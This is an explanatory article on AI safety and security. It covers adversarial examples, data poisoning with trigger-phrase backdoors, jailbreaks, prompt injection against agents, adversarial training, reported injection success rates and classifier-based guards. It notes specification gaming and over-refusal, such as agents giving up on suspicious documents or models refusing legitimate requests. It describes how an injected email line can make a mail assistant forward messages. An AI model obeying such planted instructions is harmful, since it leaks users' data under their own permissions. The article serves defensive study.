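# Safety and security of AI systems under attack and in unexpected conditions

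## What it means for an AI system to behave in a controlled, well-understood way

AI safety and security is a field of engineering concerned with keeping AI systems within acceptable bounds when somebody attacks them or when they run into conditions nobody planned for. Engineers have worked on both problems for decades with ordinary machines and software. AI adds a difficulty because nobody writes down most of the system's behaviour. In machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, developers supply many examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the program's outputs fit the examples. The resulting model may do its job very well, but it has no line of code that an inspector could read to find out what it will do with an input unlike those examples.

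At a conference on spam at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed how one learning spam filter could find words to add to a junk message so that another filter would let it through. From about 2013, Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and others showed that neural networks, the layered models that now dominate the field, can also be fooled, although many researchers had hoped that more complicated models would hold up better. An attacker who knows a network's internal numbers can calculate small changes to an input that make the network give a wrong answer. Developers have since put such models in charge of cars and of software that acts on a user's behalf, so an attacker may now be able to make a system take the wrong action.

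### The demand in the 2016 plan

In October 2016 the US government put the goal into one sentence. It appears in the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), a list of priorities for federally funded research from the body through which the White House coordinates science policy. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies concerns safety and security. In the executive summary the Council asked for assurance, before AI systems come into widespread use, that they will operate safely and securely "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner". The chapter on the same strategy has a shorter version, just "in a controlled manner", with no reason given for the cut. (The plan's entry in the government's data catalogue carries the fuller wording.)

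The missing words matter because people can control something without understanding it. A locked cage controls an animal even if nobody can predict what the animal will do. The Council never defined its three terms, but on one reading, "well-defined" adds that somebody has written down what counts as acceptable behaviour, and "well-understood" adds that people can explain why the system behaves as it does and so predict what it will do next. The 2016 text comes closest to defining them when it describes complex systems that people already trust, such as the manual controls of a vehicle. It says that users can see how these systems operate, others can evaluate them, and the user can take back control.

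"Assurance" has a firmer meaning. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a booklet from Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, describes it as gathering evidence, often from several parties, and arranging that evidence in a logical argument so that decision-makers know how much confidence the system deserves. With too little assurance, people may use an unsafe system too early or hold back a good one too long.

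The National Science and Technology Council revised its plan twice and gradually dropped the demand for controlled, well-understood behavior. The first update, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), keeps the short version of the demand in the chapter, but its summary mentions only designing systems that are reliable, dependable, safe and trustworthy. The second, *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), contains neither version. In it, the Council describes how much testing is enough before deployment as a fundamental question for systems whose output can vary from run to run or that nobody can fully explain.

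That looks like a retreat from a condition that systems should meet to a question that researchers should study. The newer text may also be more candid, since by 2023 nobody knew how to meet the condition for the most capable models. The original sentence was never binding, because all three documents set research priorities. The Council noted in 2019 that the update deliberately did not address policy or regulation.

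In April 2025 the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 strategic plan. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists many possible priorities, including robustness in changing environments and research into standards, security and reliability. *America's AI Action Plan*, from the same year, has a heading on investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model. Control and understanding are therefore both research goals again, though a rewritten strategic plan does not seem to have appeared yet.

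### Four reasons why it is hard

In 2016, the Council gave four reasons why AI systems are difficult to make safe and secure, citing a 2015 Department of Defense presentation on autonomy. The list stayed in the 2019 update but was removed in 2023. The reasons are still largely valid, with one exception.

Many AI systems work in environments with more possible states than anyone can examine or test, and they may meet conditions that their designers did not consider. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a street, such as whether it is raining or whether a van is parked there, give about a million combinations, even if nothing moves. A hundred-word message drawn from a vocabulary of ten thousand words can take 10^400 forms. Most of these are nonsense, but there are still far too many to test. A report on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, also warns that testing has practical limits, which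 it attributes to the black-box nature of AI and to underspecified requirements.

The next reason is what the Council called emergent behaviour. If a system goes on learning after its release, its later behaviour is hard to predict because it depends on periods of learning that nobody supervised. In its original form, this reason now applies least well, because the internal numbers of most commercial language models (models trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) stay fixed between releases. But many assistants still change their behaviour after release because they keep notes on their users, search the web and load new documents. The system in use on a given day may therefore differ from the one that the testers examined, even though the model inside is the same.

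Another problem is goal misspecification. Human aims are difficult to translate into computer instructions, so the programmed goal may differ from what the programmer intended. An assistant told to keep an inbox empty could do so by archiving everything unread. The 2023 update calls a related problem specification gaming, where a system gradually learns to satisfy a numerical requirement without accomplishing the task. An attacker can also exploit the gap between the programmed and intended goals to do harm without making the system break any written rule.

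The last reason is that how well a system performs often depends on how its users respond, and users vary. The report on ONR's site describes operators who may have to act as intelligent supervisors and diagnose an AI system's failures as they emerge, which is difficult after watching the system work correctly for hours.

An attacker makes all four problems worse by picking an untested state, supplying documents that the system will load, looking for the gap between the written goal and the intended one, and wearing down the person who is supposed to approve each step. The four reasons do not cover attacks, which the Council discussed separately in the same chapter. There it called for AI in critical systems to be robust against accidents and secure against deliberate attack.

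### A working definition

Before anyone can check a system against the Council's adjectives, somebody has to fill them in. A usable definition of controlled, well-understood behaviour has four parts:

1. stated bounds on what the system may do;
2. a statement of the inputs and the attackers for which those bounds hold;
3. evidence that they do hold;
4. a safe response for when the stated conditions fail.

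One example is an assistant that reads and sends a user's mail. It is an agent, meaning a language model with tools through which it can act, in this case a connection to the mailbox. Another example is a driverless car, in which neural networks turn data from cameras and other sensors into a picture of the road, and other software steers and brakes. A filled-in definition for each might look like this.

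| | Mail assistant | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Never sends the contents of the mailbox to anyone the user has not chosen | Keeps a safe distance from people and vehicles; stays under the speed limit |
| Inputs and attackers | Any incoming message, including one from a stranger who knows how the assistant works; nobody who already has the user's password | Mapped city streets without snow or flooding; people who tamper with road signs, but nobody who can rewrite the car's software |
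| Evidence | Attacks by hired testers; inspection of the code that handles sending | Simulation, supervised test drives, analysis of the brakes |
| Safe response | Saves a draft and waits for the user | Slows down, pulls over and stops |

The parts depend on each other. No engineer can guarantee a bound on a system's behavior without stating the conditions under which it holds, because a deep enough flood or a well enough placed intruder could always break it. Evidence is of little use until someone has specified the claim it is meant to support. Responding safely when the conditions no longer hold is difficult too. The system has to detect the change, which it may be bad at, and stopping is only safe in some places, since a car that stops in a tunnel, for example, creates a new hazard.

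A system can also keep to its written bounds without doing what its users need. The Council distinguished between verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, and validation, which establishes that it meets its users' actual needs. The mail assistant could pass verification and fail validation. If the user has chosen an address book of two thousand people as permitted recipients, the assistant can forward a medical letter to any of them and stay within its bounds, even if the user would not want that person to see it.

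The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. According to Dstl, a system needs a great deal of assurance when thousands of copies run for years, or when failure is likely and would have serious consequences, as with aircraft that cross the Atlantic. A handful of copies in brief use may need less. Both examples, the mail assistant and the car, need a great deal of assurance, because a popular mail assistant in effect runs as millions of copies with the same weaknesses, and the car can kill someone.

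### Safety, security, and what goes wrong

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by the system, whatever the reason it failed. Security is the protection of the system's integrity, availability and secrets against attackers. In 2023, the Council defined both terms similarly but more narrowly, tying safety to preventing new harm and security to monitoring the system's integrity.

Safety and security overlap but are not the same. A car whose worn brakes fail has a safety problem but not a security problem. A thief who copies a company's model from a server has breached security, even though the model still works as before and nobody has been harmed yet. If someone tampers with a road sign and a car crashes as a result, both safety and security have failed.

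Safety and security can conflict. A self-driving car that stops whenever its sensors return unexpected readings is safer in unusual weather. But the same feature lets anyone block a street by painting something that confuses the sensors, and an attacker who cannot make the car crash may settle for disabling it. Designers who think only about accidents tend to miss this risk.

Safety failures have different causes and need different remedies. In a fault, part of the system breaks or contains a mistake, such as when a camera dies or a programmer swaps two units. In an anomaly, every part works as built, but the system meets an input or condition unlike those it was designed, trained or tested for, such as a lorry carrying traffic lights down the motorway, and nobody arranged it. In an attack, someone has arranged the input or condition deliberately. The camera may record the same picture in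 an anomaly and an attack, but the lorry drives off, whereas an attacker who has found something that works will do it again. A NASA monitoring program that the Council presented as a success in 2016 flags unusual readings from spacecraft and aircraft. It deals with faults and anomalies, which, unlike attackers, don't try to make the readings look normal.

### Why a good average says little about an attacker

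Developers usually report a model's average performance on test inputs that resemble everyday use. If L(x) is the harm that follows from input x, and D is the distribution of inputs in normal operation, such a test estimates the average of L(x) over D. An attacker looks for the largest L(x) over a different set, A, which contains every input the attacker can produce. The average over D can be arbitrarily close to zero even when the maximum over A is disastrous, provided the harmful inputs are rare enough in normal operation.

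A mail assistant might handle 999,999 out of a million ordinary messages correctly, but that would be almost no evidence of how it handles a message written specifically to exploit it, because ordinary correspondents don't write such messages. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a single attempt works with probability p, and attempts are independent, at least one of n attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent. A good attacker learns from each failure, which raises the chance of success above the formula's figure, but a defender who notices the first fifty attempts and blocks the sender lowers it. The 2023 update describes the basic asymmetry as many against one, because the defence must stop every attack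 and the attacker needs only one to succeed.

The average is more informative for faults and anomalies than for attacks, because no adversary is searching for the worst case. Even so, a low failure rate can add up to many failures at scale. If ten thousand cars each drive a thousand hours a year, with one dangerous failure per million hours, there will be about ten such failures a year.

No system can withstand an attacker who can do anything, so security engineers begin with a threat model, which states who may attack, what they can see and change, and what they want. The threat model fixes the set A, and much of the disagreement about whether a defence works is disagreement about A. In many laboratory studies of image recognition, the attacker may alter every pixel by a tiny amount. Someone standing by the road can't do that to a car's camera but can tamper with a sign. Nick Frosst, then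 a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that removing a stop sign is a much easier way to make a car miss it than designing a deceptive sticker. A threat model that covers stickers but not missing signs therefore leaves out the more likely danger.

### The main kinds of attack

The 2019 update sorts the attacks researchers knew of by then into three types, in which an attacker gets an AI system to do, learn or reveal the wrong thing.

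An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Many stop working after a small rotation or a change of light, but others are more robust. Researchers 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern that led Google's image recognition to label it a rifle from any angle. The security company McAfee stuck a two-inch strip of black tape on a speed limit sign, which led an older driver-assistance system in Tesla cars to take the car 50 miles per hour over the limit.

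In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants material in the data from which a model learns. One aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. In 2025, researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained language models of several sizes, the largest more than twenty times the smallest. They found that 250 planted documents were enough in every case to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number did not grow with the amount of training data, so more data did not dilute the poison. The researchers did not establish whether such a backdoor survives the further training that commercial models go through, and gibberish is a relatively harmless output.

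"Reveal" covers the theft of models and data. An attacker may copy the model's files, build an imitation by querying the original many times, or infer private data from the model's answers, which is called model inversion.

Language models have since brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in content that the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. For example, a stranger can email the owner of a mail assistant and include a line telling the assistant to forward the last ten messages. If the assistant follows that instruction, it sends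 them using the owner's permissions, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a password.

Finally, attackers can target the systems around the model with ordinary cyberattacks, such as stealing credentials, exploiting bugs in the surrounding code, or tampering with components from suppliers. The Council singled out the supply chain in 2023 because developers rely on only a few tools to build and run AI systems, so anyone who corrupts one of those tools could reach many systems. These attacks get less attention in AI research than inputs designed to fool a model, but they matter just as much, since an intruder who controls a car's software can misdirect the car without fooling its model.

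### Five design philosophies

Designers have proposed quite different ways to keep a system within its bounds under attack or in unexpected conditions, and most real products combine several. The proposals differ in what they assume about how much tests can show, whether anyone can write the requirements down precisely, and whether people have to understand what happens inside the model.

- Train the model itself until it resists attack, so that the mail assistant reads the stranger's instruction and does not act on it.
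- Put many protective layers around the model, each of them imperfect, so that an attack has to get through all of them.
- Treat the model as untrusted, and let separate software limit what it can do, whatever text it has read.
- Prove mathematically that the system stays within its bounds for every input of a stated kind.
- Run the system only in conditions that its designers know well, and switch to something simpler and safer as soon as it leaves them.

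## The view that the model itself must be trained to resist attack

The argument for training the model is that some attacks can be recognized only by understanding what a request means. Suppose the owner of an email assistant asks it to handle her morning's email. Her landlord has asked for a copy of the signed lease, and so has a stranger who claims to work for the landlord and writes from an old address that is still in her contacts. In both cases the assistant would send the same file to a permitted recipient, so a program that only checks permissions could not tell the two requests apart. Distinguishing them requires working out what the owner wanted and why the second request is odd, and if no person is watching, only the language model can do that.

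Some attacks aim only to change an agent's answer to the user's own question, so software that limits the agent's actions has nothing to block. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asks an agent to diagnose a patient, and an attacker plants instructions to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A model that the team had trained to resist attacks gave the correct diagnosis, while one with an older style of training gave a wrong one. Across 481 cases in which the attacker's request resembled the user's, attacks on the team's model succeeded 58.8 per cent of the time before this training and 12.3 per cent after it.

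The agent also has to finish its work. It can refuse a jailbreak, because the user is the attacker. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that in a prompt injection the user wants something legitimate, and the information she needs is next to the hostile text. When they used PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, one type of attack succeeded in only 0.24 per cent of attacked tasks, but the agent completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks. Against an agent they had trained to ignore the hostile text, attacks succeeded slightly more often, in 1.43 per cent of attacked tasks, but the agent completed 58 per cent of its users' tasks.

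Finally, resistance trained into a model is present in every product that uses the model. Many companies connect the same few models to their own tools, and some will never install a filter or write a security policy. Training also adds little time to each task. The trained version of one small model took between 0.5 seconds less and 0.6 seconds more per task than the original.

### Putting the attacker inside the training

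Ordinary training looks for the internal numbers, or weights, that make a model's average error on its examples as small as possible. Adversarial training aims at the worst case instead. Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT gave it its standard form in a paper presented in 2018:

min over θ of { average over (x, y) in D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] }

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is the correct answer. The attacker adds a change δ, chosen from S, the set of changes that the threat model permits. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is when its weights are θ. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any permitted change to that input can cause. The average runs over D, the distribution of ordinary examples, and the outer minimization finds the weights that make this average as low as possible.

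A small example shows why the two kinds of training can choose different models. A program has to recognise stop signs from 101 measurements. One measures redness and is +1 for 95 out of 100 stop signs and −1 for the five that have faded. The other 100 measure faint patterns in the pixels, and each is +0.05 for every stop sign. Other signs give the opposite readings. The program answers "stop sign" when its score is above zero, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The attacker may shift each measurement by up to 0.1.

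Suppose the weights make the program add up the hundred faint patterns. Every stop sign then scores 100 × 0.05 = 5, so the ordinary loss is 0. But the attacker can push each pattern down to −0.05, which turns the score into −5, and the worst-case loss is 1. Now suppose the program uses only redness. It gets the five faded signs wrong, for an ordinary loss of 0.05, but the attacker can only lower a reading of 1 to 0.9, so the worst-case loss is also 0.05. Ordinary training therefore leads to a program that uses the faint patterns, while adversarial training leads to one that uses redness. No blend of the two gets the faded signs right and also withstands the attacker on the rest, so in this example a robust program misreads five signs in a hundred.

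Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so the training program approximates it. The program finds the small change that raises the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats this several times while staying within S. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The method's weakness is that if the search misses the worst input, the model never trains on it.

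RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well image classifiers resist attack. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and lorries. The attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3 per cent of the range. Models are tested with AutoAttack, which RobustBench describes as a group of attacks, some with access to the model's internals and some without. An ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.78 per cent to zero under these attacks. The 2018 model from Madry and colleagues scored 44.04 per cent under attack and 87.14 per cent on unaltered pictures.

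As of April 2026 the best entry had 73.71 per cent robust accuracy and 93.68 per cent ordinary accuracy. Its developers trained it in 2024 with 300 million artificial images, about 6,000 for every real photograph in the training set. The loss of ordinary accuracy has almost disappeared, but accuracy is still about 20 percentage points lower under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top entry has 75.22 per cent ordinary accuracy and, according to RobustBench, 42.67 per cent under attack. These are poor results for such a narrow threat model, after years of work on a task far simpler than driving.

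### From pixels to instructions

An attacker who writes an email is not limited to tiny changes, so for a language model S contains every text that fits in the message. The search is also harder, because a training program can change a colour value by 1 per cent but can only change a word by replacing it.

Developers therefore started with the simpler task of teaching models whose instructions to follow. The software around a chat model labels each piece of text as coming from the developer who built the product, the user, or a third-party source such as a web page. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to rank these sources in that order, which they called the "instruction hierarchy". The training includes conflicts between sources, such as a web page containing an instruction to ignore the user's question, and favours answers that follow the higher-ranked source. Lower-ranked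 instructions still count when they don't conflict with higher-ranked ones, so a user can ask for an answer in French if the developer has not ruled it out.

Ranking depends on correct labels. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent knows which text to trust and that an attacker can't relabel a web page as a message from the user. Even with correct labels, the model may not follow the ranking. When He and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, a freely available model that OpenAI had trained in this way, an automated search with up to 248 attempts per task hijacked it in 92.5 per cent of 40 tasks. However, the team had chosen these tasks because a different, unprotected model had already failed on them.

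The next step is to train against an attacker that adapts, as with images. He and colleagues cite Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pair automated attackers with adversarial training. A common method is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. The attacking model earns 1 point when the agent carries out the planted task. Later the agent trains on the successful attacks and earns 1 point only if it finishes the user's task without doing the attacker's. The attacking model stands in for the formula's inner maximum and the agent's training for its outer minimum.

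Chen and colleagues used a search that needed less computation. For each training example, one language model proposed eight wordings of an injection, the model being trained responded to each, and another model scored the responses and suggested improvements. Thirty rounds of this produced 240 attempts per example, or about 4.6 million over the 19,157 examples. The run took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors for a model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

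Chen and colleagues also changed the goal of the training. The older method, Meta-SecAlign, kept the new model close to the original so that it would stay useful, but it compared the two on texts that contained injections, where the original model tends to obey the attacker. The new method instead compares the new model's answer to an injected text with the original model's answer to the same text without the injection. The original model's answer to the clean text is a useful and safe target, and developers can compute it because they planted the injection themselves.

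### What developers reported in 2026

Most of the public evidence on the largest commercial models is in system cards, the reports developers publish with a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 covers robustness to prompt injection. One test, from the security firm Gray Swan, gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. The table shows the rates given in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

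| Model | Developer | Chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 per cent for Opus 5 and 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. OpenAI has since described its newer GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

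In the card's tests of agents that use a web browser, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2 per cent. The tests also used Anthropic's own software, so safeguards outside the model may have contributed. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of single attempts by Gray Swan's automated attacker from 7.03 per cent to 2.09 per cent.

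Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting and on how many times the attacker tries. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt.

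Results from a few attempts are also hard to extrapolate to many. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been about 99 per cent. Presumably attacks almost never succeed in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. Opus 5 is clearly harder to hijack than its predecessors, but results from 15 attempts are weak evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who makes a thousand. The figures also don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, since each new model differs in its general training too.

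### When more attacks made a weaker defence

In November 2026, He and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm reported a test of whether training a model against a larger number of successful attacks makes it more resistant. They ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which use reinforcement learning to write prompt injections, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282.

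The team then trained copies of each model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation, in which the model learns to copy what it would have done without the attack. They tested every copy against three attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks in banking, travel, office work and the workplace chat service Slack. Neither the tasks nor the attacks had appeared in training. One attack used fixed texts, and the other two kept rewriting their injections for about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the share of the 40 tasks that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. Its last column is for the team's own attack program, part of a system they named PIPETTE.

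| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four settings, the larger collection produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues attribute this at least partly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it gets the most reward by repeating it. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the trick or adding irrelevant text. The agent then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks and may remain vulnerable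 to other tricks.

To check this, the team had language models describe the technique behind each attack, then condensed the descriptions into a dictionary of basic techniques. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explained a set of attacks that the programs had never produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine rounds.

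PIPETTE uses the same score as part of the attacker's reward. A successful attack earns a bonus when the dictionary explains it poorly, and the program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps so that a new trick soon stops earning the bonus. PIPETTE reached about 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

The other half of PIPETTE changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest content contains an instruction and whether its planned action serves the user's request. Training also gives feedback on individual words, favouring those the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection than if told to obey it. With the full system, the two searching attacks hijacked 0 to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks across three models. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger search succeeded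 in 5 per cent of tasks, compared with 30 per cent against a rival training method and 70 per cent against the untrained model.

The sample is small, though. Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the headline difference is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. If the two results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten. In two of the other settings the two older programs differ by a single task, and in the third by two. On Llama-8B their collections were also nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 attacks), so those results are little evidence about the effect of collection size. The team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the percentages are stress-test results, not estimates of everyday risk. They also have not compared the scoring model with human judgement or shown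 that repetition is the only cause.

The improvement from PIPETTE's more varied attacks appears in all four settings, so it is better supported than the claim that more attacks can hurt. A developer who advertises training against thousands of successful attacks should be able to say how many different techniques those attacks used.

### Attacks that nobody has seen

Critics of this approach argue that a model learns to resist the attacks in its training data, while real attackers invent new ones. Tests of Meta-SecAlign support this argument. Chen and colleagues found that fixed attack texts succeeded against an 8-billion-weight Llama model in 1.8 per cent of cases. An automated search that other researchers had used to test twelve published defences succeeded in 89.1 per cent when given 800 attempts per case.

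Chen and colleagues reply that Meta-SecAlign was trained on weak attacks. They trained their own model on strong ones, and the same search succeeded against it in only 12.3 per cent of cases, even though they had not trained it against that search. The resistance also carried over to agent tasks. They trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on the saved attacks, which involved only simple instructions and no agent tasks. With up to 800 attempts per task, the search hijacked this model in 8.8 per cent of 80 agent tasks from AgentDojo, compared with 78.8 per cent for Meta-SecAlign and 81.3 per cent for the untrained model.

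Training can protect a model against attacks it was not trained on, so the strong form of the objection is wrong, but a weaker form still holds. Seven broken tasks out of 80 would be a bad result for a mail assistant that any stranger can write to, although a defender might notice someone making 800 attempts. The main tests also assume that the attacker cannot see the model's weights, but Chen and colleagues have published them. However many attacks fail, adversarial training cannot show that no worse input exists. Certified robustness aims to show this. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

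### The price in usefulness

The other common complaint is that robust models are less accurate or refuse too much. The stop-sign example shows how this can happen. In practice, when He and colleagues trained Llama-8B by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed when not under attack fell from 40.21 to 15.46 per cent. An agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack but not very useful. Commercial models can have a similar problem with harmful requests from users. In cybersecurity tests of its coding product, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

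Defenders of the approach can answer that much of this loss of usefulness comes from crude training. Under a single pass-or-fail mark, an agent scores 0 both for obeying the attacker and for ignoring the attacker but stopping too early, so training treats the two mistakes the same way. With feedback on individual words, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86 per cent for the original. Chen and colleagues likewise found almost no change in their larger model's average score on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions (88.9 per cent before and 89.1 after). These results are evidence that, at least for prompt injection, making a model robust need not make it much less useful.

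Standard tests may still miss cases in which the trained model ignores instructions the user wants it to follow. Chen and colleagues train their model to ignore every instruction in untrusted content, and they exclude cases in which the agent should follow one because it fits the user's wishes. Yet people often ask assistants to do what an email says, as with the landlord's request for the lease. The closest check in the study is a set of 60 tasks in which outside content is supposed to affect the agent's next step. The model completed 71.7 per cent of them both before and after training. That is encouraging, but 60 tasks are few, and none of them tests whether the assistant can tell the landlord from the stranger when both messages carry the same label.

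## The view that protection comes from many layers around the model

After adversarial training, an automated search could still hijack Chen and colleagues' agent in 7 out of 80 tasks. People who rely on layers expect some attacks to get past any single defence. A bank has locks, cameras, an alarm and a limit on withdrawals because none of them will stop every thief. Security engineers call this defence in depth. In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the principle to AI agents and argue that protecting the components one at a time is not enough, because connecting a language model to other software creates risks of its own.

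A company that offers a language model over the internet can check who opens an account, limit how many requests each account sends, filter the requests, train the model to refuse harmful ones, filter the answers, search its records for suspicious patterns, and fix the weaknesses that turn up. An attacker then has to get past several filters, and each attempt takes time or money and leaves a trace in the company's records.

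Weak layers can also strengthen each other. The attack that works once in a thousand tries has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If the company closes an account after 20 attempts, the chance per account drops to 2 per cent. The attacker can get back to 63 per cent by opening 50 accounts, but a check on new accounts makes that harder, even though the check cannot detect an attack.

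### How a classifier guards a language model

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier is a model that sorts its inputs into categories, here harmful and harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to answer the great majority of forbidden questions in a field. They reason that an amateur would need many detailed answers to build such a weapon and could not tell which were wrong.

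Developers build the classifiers in six steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. Recipes for mustard are fine, for instance, but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers of both kinds.
3. Other programs translate and reword these examples, disguise some of them in the style of known jailbreaks, and generate new attacks.
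4. The developers add a stock of harmless conversations to keep false alarms down.
5. They train a language model on the whole collection to score how likely a text is to be harmful.
6. They choose the score above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept those that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms.

If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the constitution and repeat the other steps without retraining the model that the classifiers guard.

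In the 2025 system, one classifier scores the user's request and another scores the answer while the model is still producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates s_t, the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, given its first t tokens. The system cuts the answer off as soon as s_t exceeds a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.81, it stops at the fourth token. It cannot take back text that the user has already seen. Because a single high score ends the answer, whether the system stops an answer depends on the maximum of s_t. Sharma and colleagues gradually shifted the training from the separate scores to this running maximum, which improved the classifier's performance.

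The software around a classifier can fail too. During testing, a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered, which made it seem that one attacker had found a universal jailbreak.

### Testing the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker. They invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part over two months, and the team estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on it (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports contained a method that got the prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product.

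A revised version, focused on chemical weapons, was far more practical. In automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, although the sample of 5,000 conversations was too small to rule out chance. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

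Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. According to the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. For five days nobody got through all eight questions. Four participants did so on the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The trial was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could investigate users who kept triggering the classifiers and update the system.

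### When one input defeats every layer

Sharma and colleagues compare their classifiers to slices of Swiss cheese, an image associated with the psychologist James Reason's work on accidents. Every slice has holes, but an attack gets through the stack only where the holes line up. On a sample of the red-teamers' requests, about 14 per cent of attacks succeeded against the model's trained refusals alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2 per cent, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5 per cent.

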